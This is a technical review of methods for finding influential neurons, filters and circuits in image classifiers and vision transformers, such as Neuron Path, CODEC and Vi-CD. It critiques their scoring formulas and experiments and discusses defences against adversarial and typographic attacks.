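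*CausAdv* (2024), which removes filters one at a time to detect manipulated images, describes a filter as supporting another class if removing it makes the predicted class more probable. On this view, "harmful" nodes are often just nodes that support a different class.

Repairing one class can greatly reduce accuracy on others. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed single units from a small network trained on MNIST, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of them raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%, the largest gain for any class from any unit in that layer. But overall accuracy fell by 25.4 percentage points, which a test on the digit 5 alone would have missed. Larger networks may lose less accuracy when one unit is removed, but the study found a similar mixture of gains and losses when it removed groups of filters from VGG-19.

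Ahmad and colleagues don't report accuracy on other classes after a repair, in either the paper or the supplement. Their experiment therefore shows that masking can correct some errors on a chosen class, but not that it improves the network overall.

The method is also hard to use in practice because each class has its own list of harmful nodes, and choosing the right list for a new photograph requires already knowing what it shows. A developer could permanently apply the mask for a class that the network often misses, but whether that was worthwhile would depend on how the mask affected other classes. Running the network once with each mask and comparing the results wouldn't obviously help, since each mask tends to raise the logit of its own class.

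Other work on repair takes side effects into account. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) considers, for example, how to remove a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data) while keeping the network's correct behaviour on ordinary inputs. In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), Vares and Johnson list the trade-off between fixing a fault and preserving accuracy among the main difficulties of such methods. They also note that the field has no standard benchmark.

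Masking can pass this stricter kind of test. Ghorbani and Zou studied a network that classified people's gender from photographs and was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters that contributed most to the disparity raised that accuracy to 81.9%, and average accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original dataset fell slightly.

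In another experiment, the researchers removed 16 filters from Inception-v3 to defend it against images that an attacker had subtly altered. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew which filters were missing could design a new attack.

### Stated limits and later work

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. It is meant for experts debugging a network, and it doesn't produce explanations that other people would understand. They had also tested it only on convolutional classifiers, and hoped to extend it to other designs such as transformers. Extending it to transformers would take more than a change of settings, because much of the signal in their skip connections and attention layers doesn't pass through fixed weights from one node to the next.

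In the 2023 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues described heavy computation and sensitivity to correlations between neurons as critical weaknesses of earlier methods, and said they had mitigated both by relying on causal inference. This claim is missing from the published conclusion. The running times give some support to the part about computation. The part about correlated neurons is doubtful because the search cuts one parent at a time, and none of the experiments tests it.

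No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments, and the survey by Vares and Johnson doesn't discuss the method. The closest later work may be *SALVE* (2025), which also scales weights in a trained image classifier, though only in the final layer. It first trains an autoencoder to describe the network's activations as combinations of a few features, and then weakens one feature's influence by changing each weight w from channel j to class i:

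w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

The number cⱼ measures how strongly the feature is tied to channel j, and the experimenter chooses α. The factor after wᵢⱼ does the same job as β, except that each channel gets its own value, so the channels most closely tied to the feature lose the most. (Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature instead.)

For each image, *SALVE* then finds the smallest α that brings the class logit, excluding the constant added by the final layer, down to zero. A low α means the prediction for that image relies heavily on the feature. Unlike t, this α depends on how much one has to weaken the signal, and it can differ between two images of the same class.

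## Finding chains and groups of neurons that act together

The weight-cutting search tests one parent at a time, so it can miss nodes that cover for each other. Suppose a class score depends on neuron A in an early layer and neuron B in a later one:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

When A and B are both 1 on an image, setting only one of them to 0 leaves y at 1 because the other is enough on its own. Testing them separately would therefore show no effect from either, although setting both to 0 at once lowers y to 0.

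Scoring neurons individually may also fail to reveal a path through the layers. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two transformers with nearly identical designs. Both have 12 blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small two-layer network (MLP), which processes every token separately. ViT-B-16 learned from labelled images throughout, while MAE-B-16 first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The researchers scored the MLP neurons one by one and picked the top five for each image. These top neurons were concentrated in different layers in the two networks.

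The neurons in such a list cluster in some layers and are missing from others, so the list doesn't show how information travels from the image to the output. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for a chain with one neuron in every layer. They assume that each layer needs at least one important neuron to pass the information on, which is doubtful in a network with skip connections.

### Scoring a whole chain

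Their method, Neuron Path, scores all the neurons in a chain together. It sets them to zero, raises them in step to their actual values, and adds up the gradients along the way. For chosen neurons with actual values ā₁, …, ā_N, the joint attribution score is

JAS = Σₙ āₙ × ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αā₁, …, αā_N)/∂aₗ dα

F is the probability of the correct class when the chosen neurons have the values in brackets, and α rises from 0 to 1. The researchers approximate the integral with an average over 20 steps.

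For A and B in the example, with y in place of F, each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each integral is 0.5. The score is (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2, so a joint score can detect a pair that single scores miss.

However, y changes by only 1 when A and B go from zero to their actual values. The standard method, integrated gradients, would give 1 because it multiplies each neuron's value only by that neuron's own gradient, while the joint attribution score multiplies every value by every gradient. On the large network ViT-L-32, the chains that Neuron Path found scored 1.0086 on average, although no probability can change by more than 1.

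The extra products can also cause the search to select neurons that don't affect y. If we add to the chain a neuron C with a value of 5 but no effect on y, the score rises from 2 to (1 + 1 + 5) × 1 = 7. A neuron can therefore raise the score just by being active, which is what interventions are supposed to rule out.

ViT-B-16 has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 blocks, which gives about 10⁴² possible chains. Wang and colleagues build one chain for each image with a greedy search:

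1. Score every neuron in the first layer on its own, and keep the best.
2. Score every neuron in the second layer together with the one already chosen, and keep the one that gives the highest joint score.
3. Continue in this way to the last layer, without revising earlier choices.

This reduces the number of candidates to 36,864 per image. But the first step still scores neurons one at a time. In the example, A alone scores zero because B is still active, so any first-layer neuron with even a small positive score would rank above it. The search might then never try A and B together.

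### Silencing and doubling the chain

Wang and colleagues tested the chains by setting the values of the neurons in them to zero or doubling those values, then measuring the change in accuracy on ImageNet. They compared Neuron Path with two other ways of picking one neuron per layer. The simpler one takes the most active neuron in each layer.

The other adapts a method for language models from *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020). It multiplies the gradients from each node to the next along a chain and averages the product over inputs between an uninformative baseline and the real input. If a change in one node doubles on its way to the second and shrinks to a tenth on its way to the third, the influence is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. This score depends on how the nodes affect one another, whereas the joint attribution score depends only on their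 effects on the output.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Intervention and choice of neurons | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: most active | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Zero: Influence Pattern | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Zero: Neuron Path | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |
| Double: most active | −0.33 | −0.45 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
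| Double: Influence Pattern | +0.46 | +0.83 | +1.12 | +4.15 |
| Double: Neuron Path | +2.04 | +3.06 | +5.02 | +7.28 |

Neuron Path had the largest effect in every comparison. In MAE-B-16, zeroing 12 of the 36,864 MLP neurons caused more than a quarter of all images to lose their correct label. Zeroing the most active neurons had a much smaller effect, so the search does more than pick out active neurons, despite the flaw in its formula.

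The gains from doubling can't be used to improve the classifier, because the correct class must already be known. The search uses its probability to choose which neurons to double. The score is also a poor guide to how much accuracy different networks lose. MAE-B-16 had by far the lowest average score, 0.0095, but the largest drop in accuracy.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Influence Pattern, which Lu and colleagues designed for larger units. In their main version, a node is the whole list of numbers that the language model BERT holds for one word at one layer. When they set every node outside the chosen chains to zero, a small BERT kept its full accuracy of 96% on one test of subject-verb agreement, compared with 55% when they kept the same number of randomly chosen nodes. In a finer version that separated attention heads from skip connections, skip connections made up 75.4% of the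 nodes on the chains. If vision transformers behave similarly, a chain made only of MLP neurons leaves out much of the route.

The interventions also don't show that the neurons in a chain pass information to one another. Twelve neurons that each affected the output independently, through the skip connections, could produce the same drop. The search selects neurons by gradients, and the experiment zeroes or doubles each neuron for all its receivers, so neither tests the edges between neurons. Testing them would require intervening on the edges, as edge searches in vision transformers do. A simpler check is to compare the effect of zeroing all 12 neurons with the sum of their separate effects. These differ for A and B, whose joint effect is −1 and whose separate effects add up to 0.

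Wang and colleagues also found that images of the same class tend to share neurons, and that classes with similar meanings have similar chains. This suggests that the search finds something stable, though we would expect some similarity because the search optimises the probability of the class.

### Keeping only a few neurons

If a few neurons carry most of the information, the network should still work without the rest. Wang and colleagues kept 1, 5, 10, 30 or 50 neurons per layer and zeroed a random 10% to 100% of the other MLP neurons. Accuracy was highest when they kept five and fell when they kept more. They conclude that most neurons are redundant or even harmful.

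According to an appendix to *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, the search was run on 40 images of each class, and the neurons it selected most often were kept. The reduced network was then tested on the other 10 images of that class, so the network for wolves was tested only on wolves. Its five neurons per layer may push the output towards "wolf" whatever the picture shows, and adding neurons that also serve other classes could weaken that push. This would explain why keeping five neurons worked better than keeping fifty, but testing it would require running the wolf network on pictures of other animals.

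A comparison in the appendix also weakens the case for the search. When all MLP neurons were zeroed except the five that the joint score selected in each of 12 layers, accuracy was 54.1%. Keeping the five most active neurons in each layer instead gave 53.2%. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, so the advantage is small at best. It's also unclear how much of the 54.1% came from the selected neurons, because the attention layers and skip connections were still intact and there is no result for zeroing every MLP neuron or for keeping five at random.

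### When pruning changes the computation

A reduced network can also give the right answer by a different computation from the original. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed this for methods that look for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a network's output. Earlier researchers had taken this set to be the critical pathway for an image.

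Here is a small network in which that inference fails:

S = ReLU(1 − P), y = 0.5P + S

On an image with P = 2, S is 0 and y is 1, so all the evidence comes from P. If we remove P, S becomes 1 and y is still 1. A pruning method could therefore keep only S and reproduce the output, even though S contributed nothing to it on the original image.

Khakzar and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons. Their pruning algorithm was designed to spare silent neurons, and about 69% of the neurons it kept had been silent in the full network. This shows that the pruning objective allows such solutions, but doesn't show that ordinary pruning usually finds them. A fairer example is distillation guided routing, an existing method that learns a gate for every neuron. When all gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had been silent. With random starting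 values, the selection was further from the neurons that were originally active.

The researchers also generated images to maximise the output of networks restricted to 2% of their neurons. For a picture of figs, most pathways found by pruning produced images that looked like noise, while pathways chosen by the neurons' contributions in the original network produced recognisable figs.

They addressed this by selecting neurons by contribution, calculated either as activation times gradient or with integrated gradients. Both methods give a silent neuron a score of zero. A silent neuron can still raise the joint attribution score, however. Adding one with a gradient of 1 to A and B would leave the sum of the values at 2 but raise the sum of the gradients from 1 to 2, doubling the score to 4. Silent neurons may be less of a problem in vision transformers, which usually use a smooth function instead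 of the ReLU and so rarely have activations of exactly zero.

### Building a group from its links

Neuron Path scores a chain by its effect on the output. Another approach scores the links between neurons in neighbouring layers and builds a group from the strongest ones. This approach started with manual work on InceptionV1, a convolutional network in which researchers found a unit that detects cars. That unit's three strongest incoming weights came from units that detect wheels, windows and car bodies.

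Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, automated this search. They describe their method as tracing functional connectivity, meaning how neurons' activations depend on one another for a given set of images. For neuron m in one layer and n in the next, the score on one image is

attribution(m → n) = |aₘ| × ∂‖aₙ‖/∂aₘ

where ‖aₙ‖ is the overall size of n's activation. Two neurons that merely respond to the same images score zero, because changing one doesn't affect the other. After averaging the scores over example images, the algorithm picks a fixed number of neurons per layer. It then goes back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons with others that have stronger links to the group, until the group stops changing. With 100 photographs of cars and five neurons per layer, it recovered all four units of the car circuit and added other car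 detectors.

To test whether such groups affect predictions, Rajaram and colleagues made the CatFish dataset. Each image combines two objects on a plain background, and each class is a pair of objects, such as "tabby-pajama" or "sportscar-loafer". They retrained InceptionV1 on 20 such classes and searched for the group behind each object. They then zeroed the group's neurons in one layer and restored every neuron outside the group in the next layer to its clean value. Only the group's own neurons in the second layer received the altered signal, so this intervened on many edges at once.

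Cutting the edges of the tabby group greatly reduced accuracy on classes that included a tabby and slightly raised it on the others, because the network no longer misclassified them as tabby classes. Cutting groups of the most active neurons had a much smaller effect, and cutting random groups or those with the largest weights had almost none. With the sports-car group cut, the network divided its predictions for "sportscar-loafer" roughly equally among all the classes with a loafer, so it still recognised the shoe but not the car. This is unusually clear evidence that a group carries one concept, although real photographs rarely separate objects so neatly.

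A second experiment used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can misclassify images that have words written on them, so it may label a red traffic light as green if "green traffic light" is written over it. Rajaram and colleagues found a group of neurons that responded to the text. Pruning this group removed only 6% of the edges in one part of the network and raised accuracy on these misleading images from 3% to 87%. They tried several layers and group sizes, so the best result may be somewhat optimistic.

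This pruning method zeroed the group's neurons in every layer and held all other neurons at their clean values. If the layers form a simple sequence, this has the same effect as zeroing the group only in its last layer, because the restored values block any changes from earlier layers. The CLIP result therefore shows that the group's neurons in that layer matter, but not whether the links leading to them do.

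Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, measure links without gradients, by setting a source neuron to zero and recording how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. They keep a link only if the two neurons also share enough of the images that activate them most strongly. They then follow these links forwards from each neuron that responds unusually strongly to a picture, which gives a separate group for each starting neuron. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 groups in ResNet-50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

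The method discards a link if silencing the source makes the target's activation rise, so it would miss the earlier example in which a unit for the open side of a 3 suppressed the loop detector. Requiring shared images may also remove useful links between different features, such as the link to a car detector from a wheel detector that responds most strongly to bicycles.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, trace links between learned features instead of neurons. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP's output using a small share of a large set of features. Working back from a label such as "angry", they divide the credit for each feature among the earlier features that raised it. The resulting chains run from colours and shapes to objects such as fire, and then to the abstract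 idea. Icons with written words followed a different route. They report that interventions confirmed the role of the intermediate features, but the chains still depend on how well the transcoders imitate the original MLPs.

### Grouping neurons by what they contribute

A group can also lie within one layer instead of forming a chain. Melander and colleagues estimated each channel's contribution to the top logit, as described earlier, and also looked for channels in the same layer that tend to contribute together. Their method is called CODEC, short for contribution decomposition.

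For each layer, the method starts with a table of contributions, with one row per channel and one column per image. An autoencoder learns to rebuild every column by adding up a few recurring patterns, called modes. Suppose a layer has three channels and two modes, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). An image that uses only the first mode has contributions of 2, 1 and 0, and one that uses the sum of both has contributions of 2, 2 and 3. Across the layers of ResNet-50, the modes accounted for about 85% of the variation in contributions.

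Many of the autoencoder's modes matched ImageNet classes, even though it never received class labels, and they matched better than single channels or modes built from activations. In the middle layers, some modes captured parts that several classes share. Two modes closely related to "violin" highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, even in pictures of other things.

The modes used in these experiments include only positive contributions, so they show which channels jointly support a prediction but not which channels suppress competing predictions. This omits much of what happens in early layers, where channels that strongly raise the score at some positions in the image also tend to lower it strongly at others. The raising and lowering effects become more independent in deeper layers.

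In the "black widow" experiment described earlier, Melander and colleagues removed the main channels of a class's modes. In the opposite test, they kept only those channels in the layer and removed the rest. The network could then classify the target class accurately, but not other classes. Both tests worked better with modes built from contributions than with modes built from activations. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks.

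These tests compare the target class with another class, a control that the masking experiments on the causal explanatory graphs lacked. They show that a group matters more for one class than for another. But the channels in a mode don't have to depend on one another, because the autoencoder also groups channels that independently support the same class.

Removing groups had weaker effects in the vision transformer ViT-B, though removing groups built from contributions still did more specific damage than removing those built from activations. In the deeper half of the network, removing the features whose activity best matched a class harmed other classes more than that class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these features represent a class while working against it.

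They summed each feature's contributions over all tokens, which may not suit how transformers organise information. Contributions were also spread across attention heads almost as evenly as across random groups of the same size. Removing a whole MLP or all the attention heads in one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the skip connection still carried the signal from earlier blocks.

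## Replacing edges in a vision transformer

In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues published Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), a search that tests the connections inside a vision transformer, which Neuron Path doesn't do. Vi-CD swaps the signal on one edge at a time and returns a circuit of edges for each class. Its nodes, which are larger than neurons, are the MLP in each block and the attention heads, the 12 parallel units that make up each attention layer in ViT-B.

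### The residual stream as a running sum

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it from block to block along the skip connections. Each head and each MLP reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

stream after a block = stream before it + outputs of its heads + output of its MLP

The input to any node is therefore the sum of the embedded image (the numbers the network first computes from the patches) and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Each term in this sum counts as an edge, so a head in the first block has a direct edge to the MLP in the last block.

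The residual stream is a sum of terms, so an experimenter can subtract one sender's contribution and add a replacement just before one receiver reads the stream. Every other receiver still gets the original contribution. This method can change signals carried by skip connections that cutting weights would miss.

Suppose the embedded image contributes 1 to one number, x, in the residual stream. An attention head, H, adds 3 to x for a photograph of a wolf and 0 for the same photograph without the wolf. A later MLP, M, then adds ReLU(x − 2) to x, and the final value of x is the wolf logit.

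| Edges that carry H's value from the photograph without the wolf | M reads | M adds | Wolf logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| H to M | 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| H to the logit | 4 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Real transformers also rescale the stream before each node reads it, so swapping a large contribution slightly changes the influence of all the others.

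For a whole circuit, Żukowska and colleagues write the patched input to a node v as

input to v = Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) rᵤ(x̃)]

The sum runs over all senders u before v, and rᵤ is what u adds to the stream. The clean image is x, and x̃ is its corrupted partner. The indicator iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, so every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted image.

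The term rᵤ(x) must mean u's output in the current run, which earlier swaps may have changed. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) state this explicitly for the same equation in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. In the example, after the swap on the edge from H to M, the logit must receive M's new output, 0. If it received the stored clean value, 2, the logit would stay at 6, and only edges that lead directly into the logits could change them.

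### How many edges there are

The number of edges depends on how finely one divides the inputs of an attention head. A head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream. The queries and keys determine how much each token takes from every other token, and the values supply the content. Studies of language models often give each of these three inputs its own edges. Żukowska and colleagues instead give all 12 heads in a block one shared input, the attention-input node, and treat the heads as separate only when they are the sources of edges.

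The first attention layer has one sender before it, the embedded image. Each block adds 13 senders (12 heads and an MLP), so ViT-B has 1 + 14 + … + 144 = 870 pairs of a sender and a later attention layer. Each MLP also receives from the 12 heads in its own block, so the MLPs have 870 + 144 = 1,014 incoming edges in total. The logits receive from all 157 senders.

| Edges into | Three inputs per head | One input per head | One shared input per block |
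|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31,320 | 10,440 | 870 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Logits | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 | 11,611 | 2,041 |

The counting rule seems right, because Hanna and colleagues report exactly 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, a language model that also has 12 blocks of 12 heads. Żukowska and colleagues give no total for ViT-B. Their appendix mentions only a limit of 900 "visited nodes" per search. The graph has 170 nodes, so a limit on nodes would never take effect. A limit of 900 edges would stop the search before it had tested half of the edges, which would contradict their statement that the search patches each edge at least once.

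The shared node reduces the total number of edges by a factor of 5.7. They say the factor is roughly the number of heads, which is 12, but that is correct only for the edges into attention. The other edges stay the same.

The shared node leaves the network's computation unchanged, but it makes the measurement coarser. A swap on one of these edges changes the signal for all 12 heads in a block, so opposing effects on two heads can cancel, as they did when unit A fed both B and C. An edge also covers every token, so a Vi-CD circuit shows which parts of the network exchange information about a wolf, but not where in the picture that information is.

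### Testing the edges in sequence

Vi-CD adapts a search called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed for language models. For one class, it works as follows:

1. Take 128 images that the network classifies correctly, and pair each with a copy in which inpainting has replaced the object.
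2. Run the corrupted copies and store what every node adds to the stream.
3. Start at the logits. Swap one incoming edge to its corrupted value, run the clean images, and record the change in the class logit.
4. If the change is below a threshold, leave the edge swapped for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the remaining edges into that node, then move back through the network to the input.
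6. Measure the accuracy of the resulting circuit on the class.

The appendix reverses the rule in step 4, which must be a mistake, because the reversed rule would discard the edges that matter most. The researchers set a separate threshold for each class, aiming to keep as few edges as possible while retaining over 80% of the performance. For ViT-B, the thresholds range from 0.016 to 0.072.

Leaving dropped edges swapped while testing the rest prevents the search from dropping all the edges that can substitute for one another. In the earlier example y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), either A or B is enough to keep y at 1, so a search that restored each edge after testing it would drop both. The sequential search drops the edge from A because swapping it doesn't change y, then keeps the edge from B because swapping that one as well lowers y to 0.

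The circuit that the search returns can depend on the order in which it tests edges. If either edge A or edge B is enough on its own, the search removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. The returned circuit is therefore one sufficient set of edges, and an edge outside it may have the same effect as one inside it. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results in one of their experiments.

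The sequence also makes the search slow. With 2,041 edges and 128 images, one class takes about 261,000 runs of the network, one for each pair of edge and image. With three inputs per head, a class would take more than four million runs.

### Estimating edge effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids most of these runs. If M is the class logit, it scores the edge from u to v as

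score = (rᵤ(x̃) − rᵤ(x)) · ∇ᵥM(x)

The first factor is the change a swap would make to the signal. The gradient ∇ᵥM(x) measures how much the logit responds to a tiny change in v's input, and the dot denotes the dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but swapping an edge's value can change it by a large amount. Suppose y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where an edge carries s = 2 for the clean image and s = 0 for the corrupted one. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers y from 1 to 0, but EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the gradient at s = 2 is 0.

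EAP can also overestimate an edge's effect. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP scores with the effects of real swaps in a small language model. The scores explained only about 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated the effects of the edges where the two disagreed most. They still found that EAP recovered manually identified circuits better overall than ACDC did, and suggested running EAP first, then ACDC on the remaining edges.

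Hanna and colleagues proposed a correction, EAP-IG, which borrows from integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over m blends of the corrupted and the clean input:

score = (rᵤ(x̃) − rᵤ(x)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(x̃ + (k/m)(x − x̃)), for k = 1 to m

In the example, if s rises in proportion to the blend, five steps give s = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the rest, so it averages 0.4. The score is therefore −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true effect of −1.

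EAP-IG can still rank edges differently from real swaps, because blending the images changes every edge at once. For y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), A and B rise together, and the edges from both score −0.4, although swapping either alone has no effect. This can help by revealing a pair that single swaps miss. It may also explain why, on one of six language tasks, Hanna and colleagues found a fully faithful circuit with a version of EAP-IG but not with scores from single swaps. On another task, however, circuits from real swaps soon passed 80% of the model's performance, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%.

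### Ten times fewer edges

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random pruning on the same simplified graph. They used both an ImageNet-trained ViT-B and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP with the same number of blocks and heads. Their appendix lists thresholds for 20 classes, including nine dog breeds.

On ViT-B, Vi-CD kept nearly all of the accuracy on a class while using under 10% of the 2,041 edges, or at most about 200. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, though ten is probably the upper end, since the paper elsewhere describes the circuits as "up to" ten times sparser. Using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference to EAP-IG. EAP did hardly better than random pruning. The ranking was the same on OpenCLIP.

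Part of the gap probably comes from redundancy. EAP-IG gives the edges from A and B equal scores, so any cut-off keeps both or neither, while Vi-CD keeps only one. Both edges carry the evidence, so a smaller circuit in this case isn't necessarily a more accurate account of what the network uses.

Noisy gradients may account for another part. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, NeurIPS 2025) also used gradients to find circuits in vision transformers. They corrected the gradients by pruning and rescaling the backward signal, which raised the faithfulness of neuron circuits in a ViT-B from 26.3% to 61.4%. Żukowska and colleagues don't mention such a correction for EAP or EAP-IG, so a better gradient method might come much closer to Vi-CD.

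That would matter for larger networks, where testing every edge takes too much computation. Syed and colleagues suggest narrowing the search first with a faster method. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) did something similar for attention heads in language models. They discarded the least promising heads with a fast pruning method and ran path patching on the rest, which cut the computation by 60% to 93%. On ViT-B, though, plain EAP would be a risky filter, because its ranking was barely better than chance.

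The 90% of edges outside the circuit carry everything the network computes from the photograph without the object. If snow supports the label "wolf", that support reaches the logit through edges both inside and outside the circuit. The result shows that 10% of the edges are enough to add the object's evidence to a background the network is already processing, but it doesn't show that they can classify a picture by themselves.

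### Accuracy on a single class

This comparison measures accuracy only on images of the class under study, so a circuit that predicted "wolf" for every picture would score 100%. Neuron Path's test of a few neurons per layer had the same weakness.

The search could produce such a bias by dropping edges that carry evidence against the class, just as masking the loop detector biased LeNet towards the digit 3. Vi-CD would drop such edges if it doesn't count a rise in the class logit as a change. Żukowska and colleagues describe the criterion as a small loss after removal, which suggests that it ignores rises, but they don't say so.

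This could also bias the comparison with EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute value of their scores to keep those that work against the answer. They note that choosing only the edges with the most positive scores would give circuits that perform better but leave out parts of the mechanism.

An appendix on combined circuits provides a partial test. Żukowska and colleagues took OpenCLIP circuits for the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and kept those with accuracy above 80%. For each pair of classes, they merged the edges of one circuit from each class and ran the merged circuit on images of both classes, without further training. They report that the merged circuits could tell the two classes apart.

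If one circuit always pushed towards "church" and the other towards "parachute", regardless of the image, the merged circuit would give the same answer every time and be right for half the images. The result therefore makes this crude kind of bias unlikely. But the classes in Imagenette, such as a fish, a church and a petrol pump, look very different, so a dog circuit could pass this test and still label every dog as a corgi. A stricter test would run a single circuit on images of all the other classes, especially similar ones, and count how often it wrongly predicts its own class.

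In the same appendix, the researchers searched directly for circuits that separate two classes, using equal numbers of images from each. Most of the edges in these circuits also appeared in circuits for both classes, though the researchers pooled the class circuits from many searches, which makes an edge more likely to count as shared. The network must therefore distinguish a church from a parachute largely by the content of the signals along these edges, which a list of edges leaves out. This is plausible because each edge in a ViT-B carries 768 numbers for every token.

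### Overlap between circuits

To see how repeatable the circuits are, Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches per class, each with a different sample of 128 images. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

Circuits for the same class had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. At those similarities, two circuits of 200 edges share between 150 and 178 edges. Two random sets of 200 edges from ViT-B would share about 20, for a similarity of 0.05. Of all the edges, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the searches for a class. This figure presumably excludes edges that no search selected, because circuits with under a tenth of the network's edges couldn't contain a third of them.

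Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. In both networks, most of them appeared in fewer than half of the searches.

The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy, where several overlapping sets of edges can perform the same function. Redundancy would make the sequential search's results vary, because a small difference between samples can decide whether it keeps the edge from A or the one from B, and this choice affects every later test. However, similarity rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128, so some of the disagreement may be sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes sampling error in language models, where effects vary between inputs and a cut-off turns small differences in their averages into different circuits, even when each measurement is exact.

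Related classes had more similar circuits in OpenCLIP. The circuits for the Pembroke and Cardigan corgis shared many more edges with each other than with those for a revolver or a tench, and the revolver's circuit was closest to those for rifles. The same pattern held for the edges that appeared in every search for a class, which suggests that chance selections didn't cause it. The pattern is consistent with the network processing similar objects along similar routes. It also adds to the concern about single-class accuracy, since the circuits for two breeds of corgi may do much the same thing.

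### Steering against misleading text

If a circuit carries a particular kind of evidence, weakening that evidence on its edges should change the prediction in the expected way. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, the misleading text on pictures that Rajaram and colleagues countered in CLIP. To find the edges in OpenCLIP that carry the text's effect, Żukowska's team used pictures with text as the clean images and the same pictures without text as the corrupted ones.

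They then steered the network, which means shifting its activations along a chosen direction. For each sender in the circuit, the direction v is the average difference between its outputs with and without the text, after scaling each output to length 1. At each token, steering changes the sender's output h to

h′ = h − α × max(0, c) × v, with c = (h · v) / (‖v‖² + ε)

c measures how much of v the output contains, α sets how strongly that part is removed, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), then c = 4, so α = 1 gives (3, 0) and α = 0.5 gives (3, 2). Outputs that point away from v stay as they are.

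Steering may not be an edge intervention. The paper says that steering applies only to edges in the circuit, but also that it changes the senders' outputs. If the changed outputs also reach receivers outside the circuit, steering is a node intervention on the circuit's senders.

The table gives average percentages over attack words, before and after steering. An attack succeeds when the network's answer is the written word.

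| Measure | Large text | Many small texts | Text along the border (bezel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.1 → 2.8 | 39.4 → 1.6 | 39.5 → 3.1 |
| Accuracy on pictures without text | 57.0 → 55.8 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 57.1 → 49.9 |
| Accuracy on pictures with text | 34.7 → 50.0 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 |

The researchers report results at the steering strength that reduces successful attacks by 90%, so the size of that drop is partly a result of their choice, and the accuracy figures are more informative. Steering against large text lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.2 percentage points and recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the text. Steering against bezel text lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 7.2 points.

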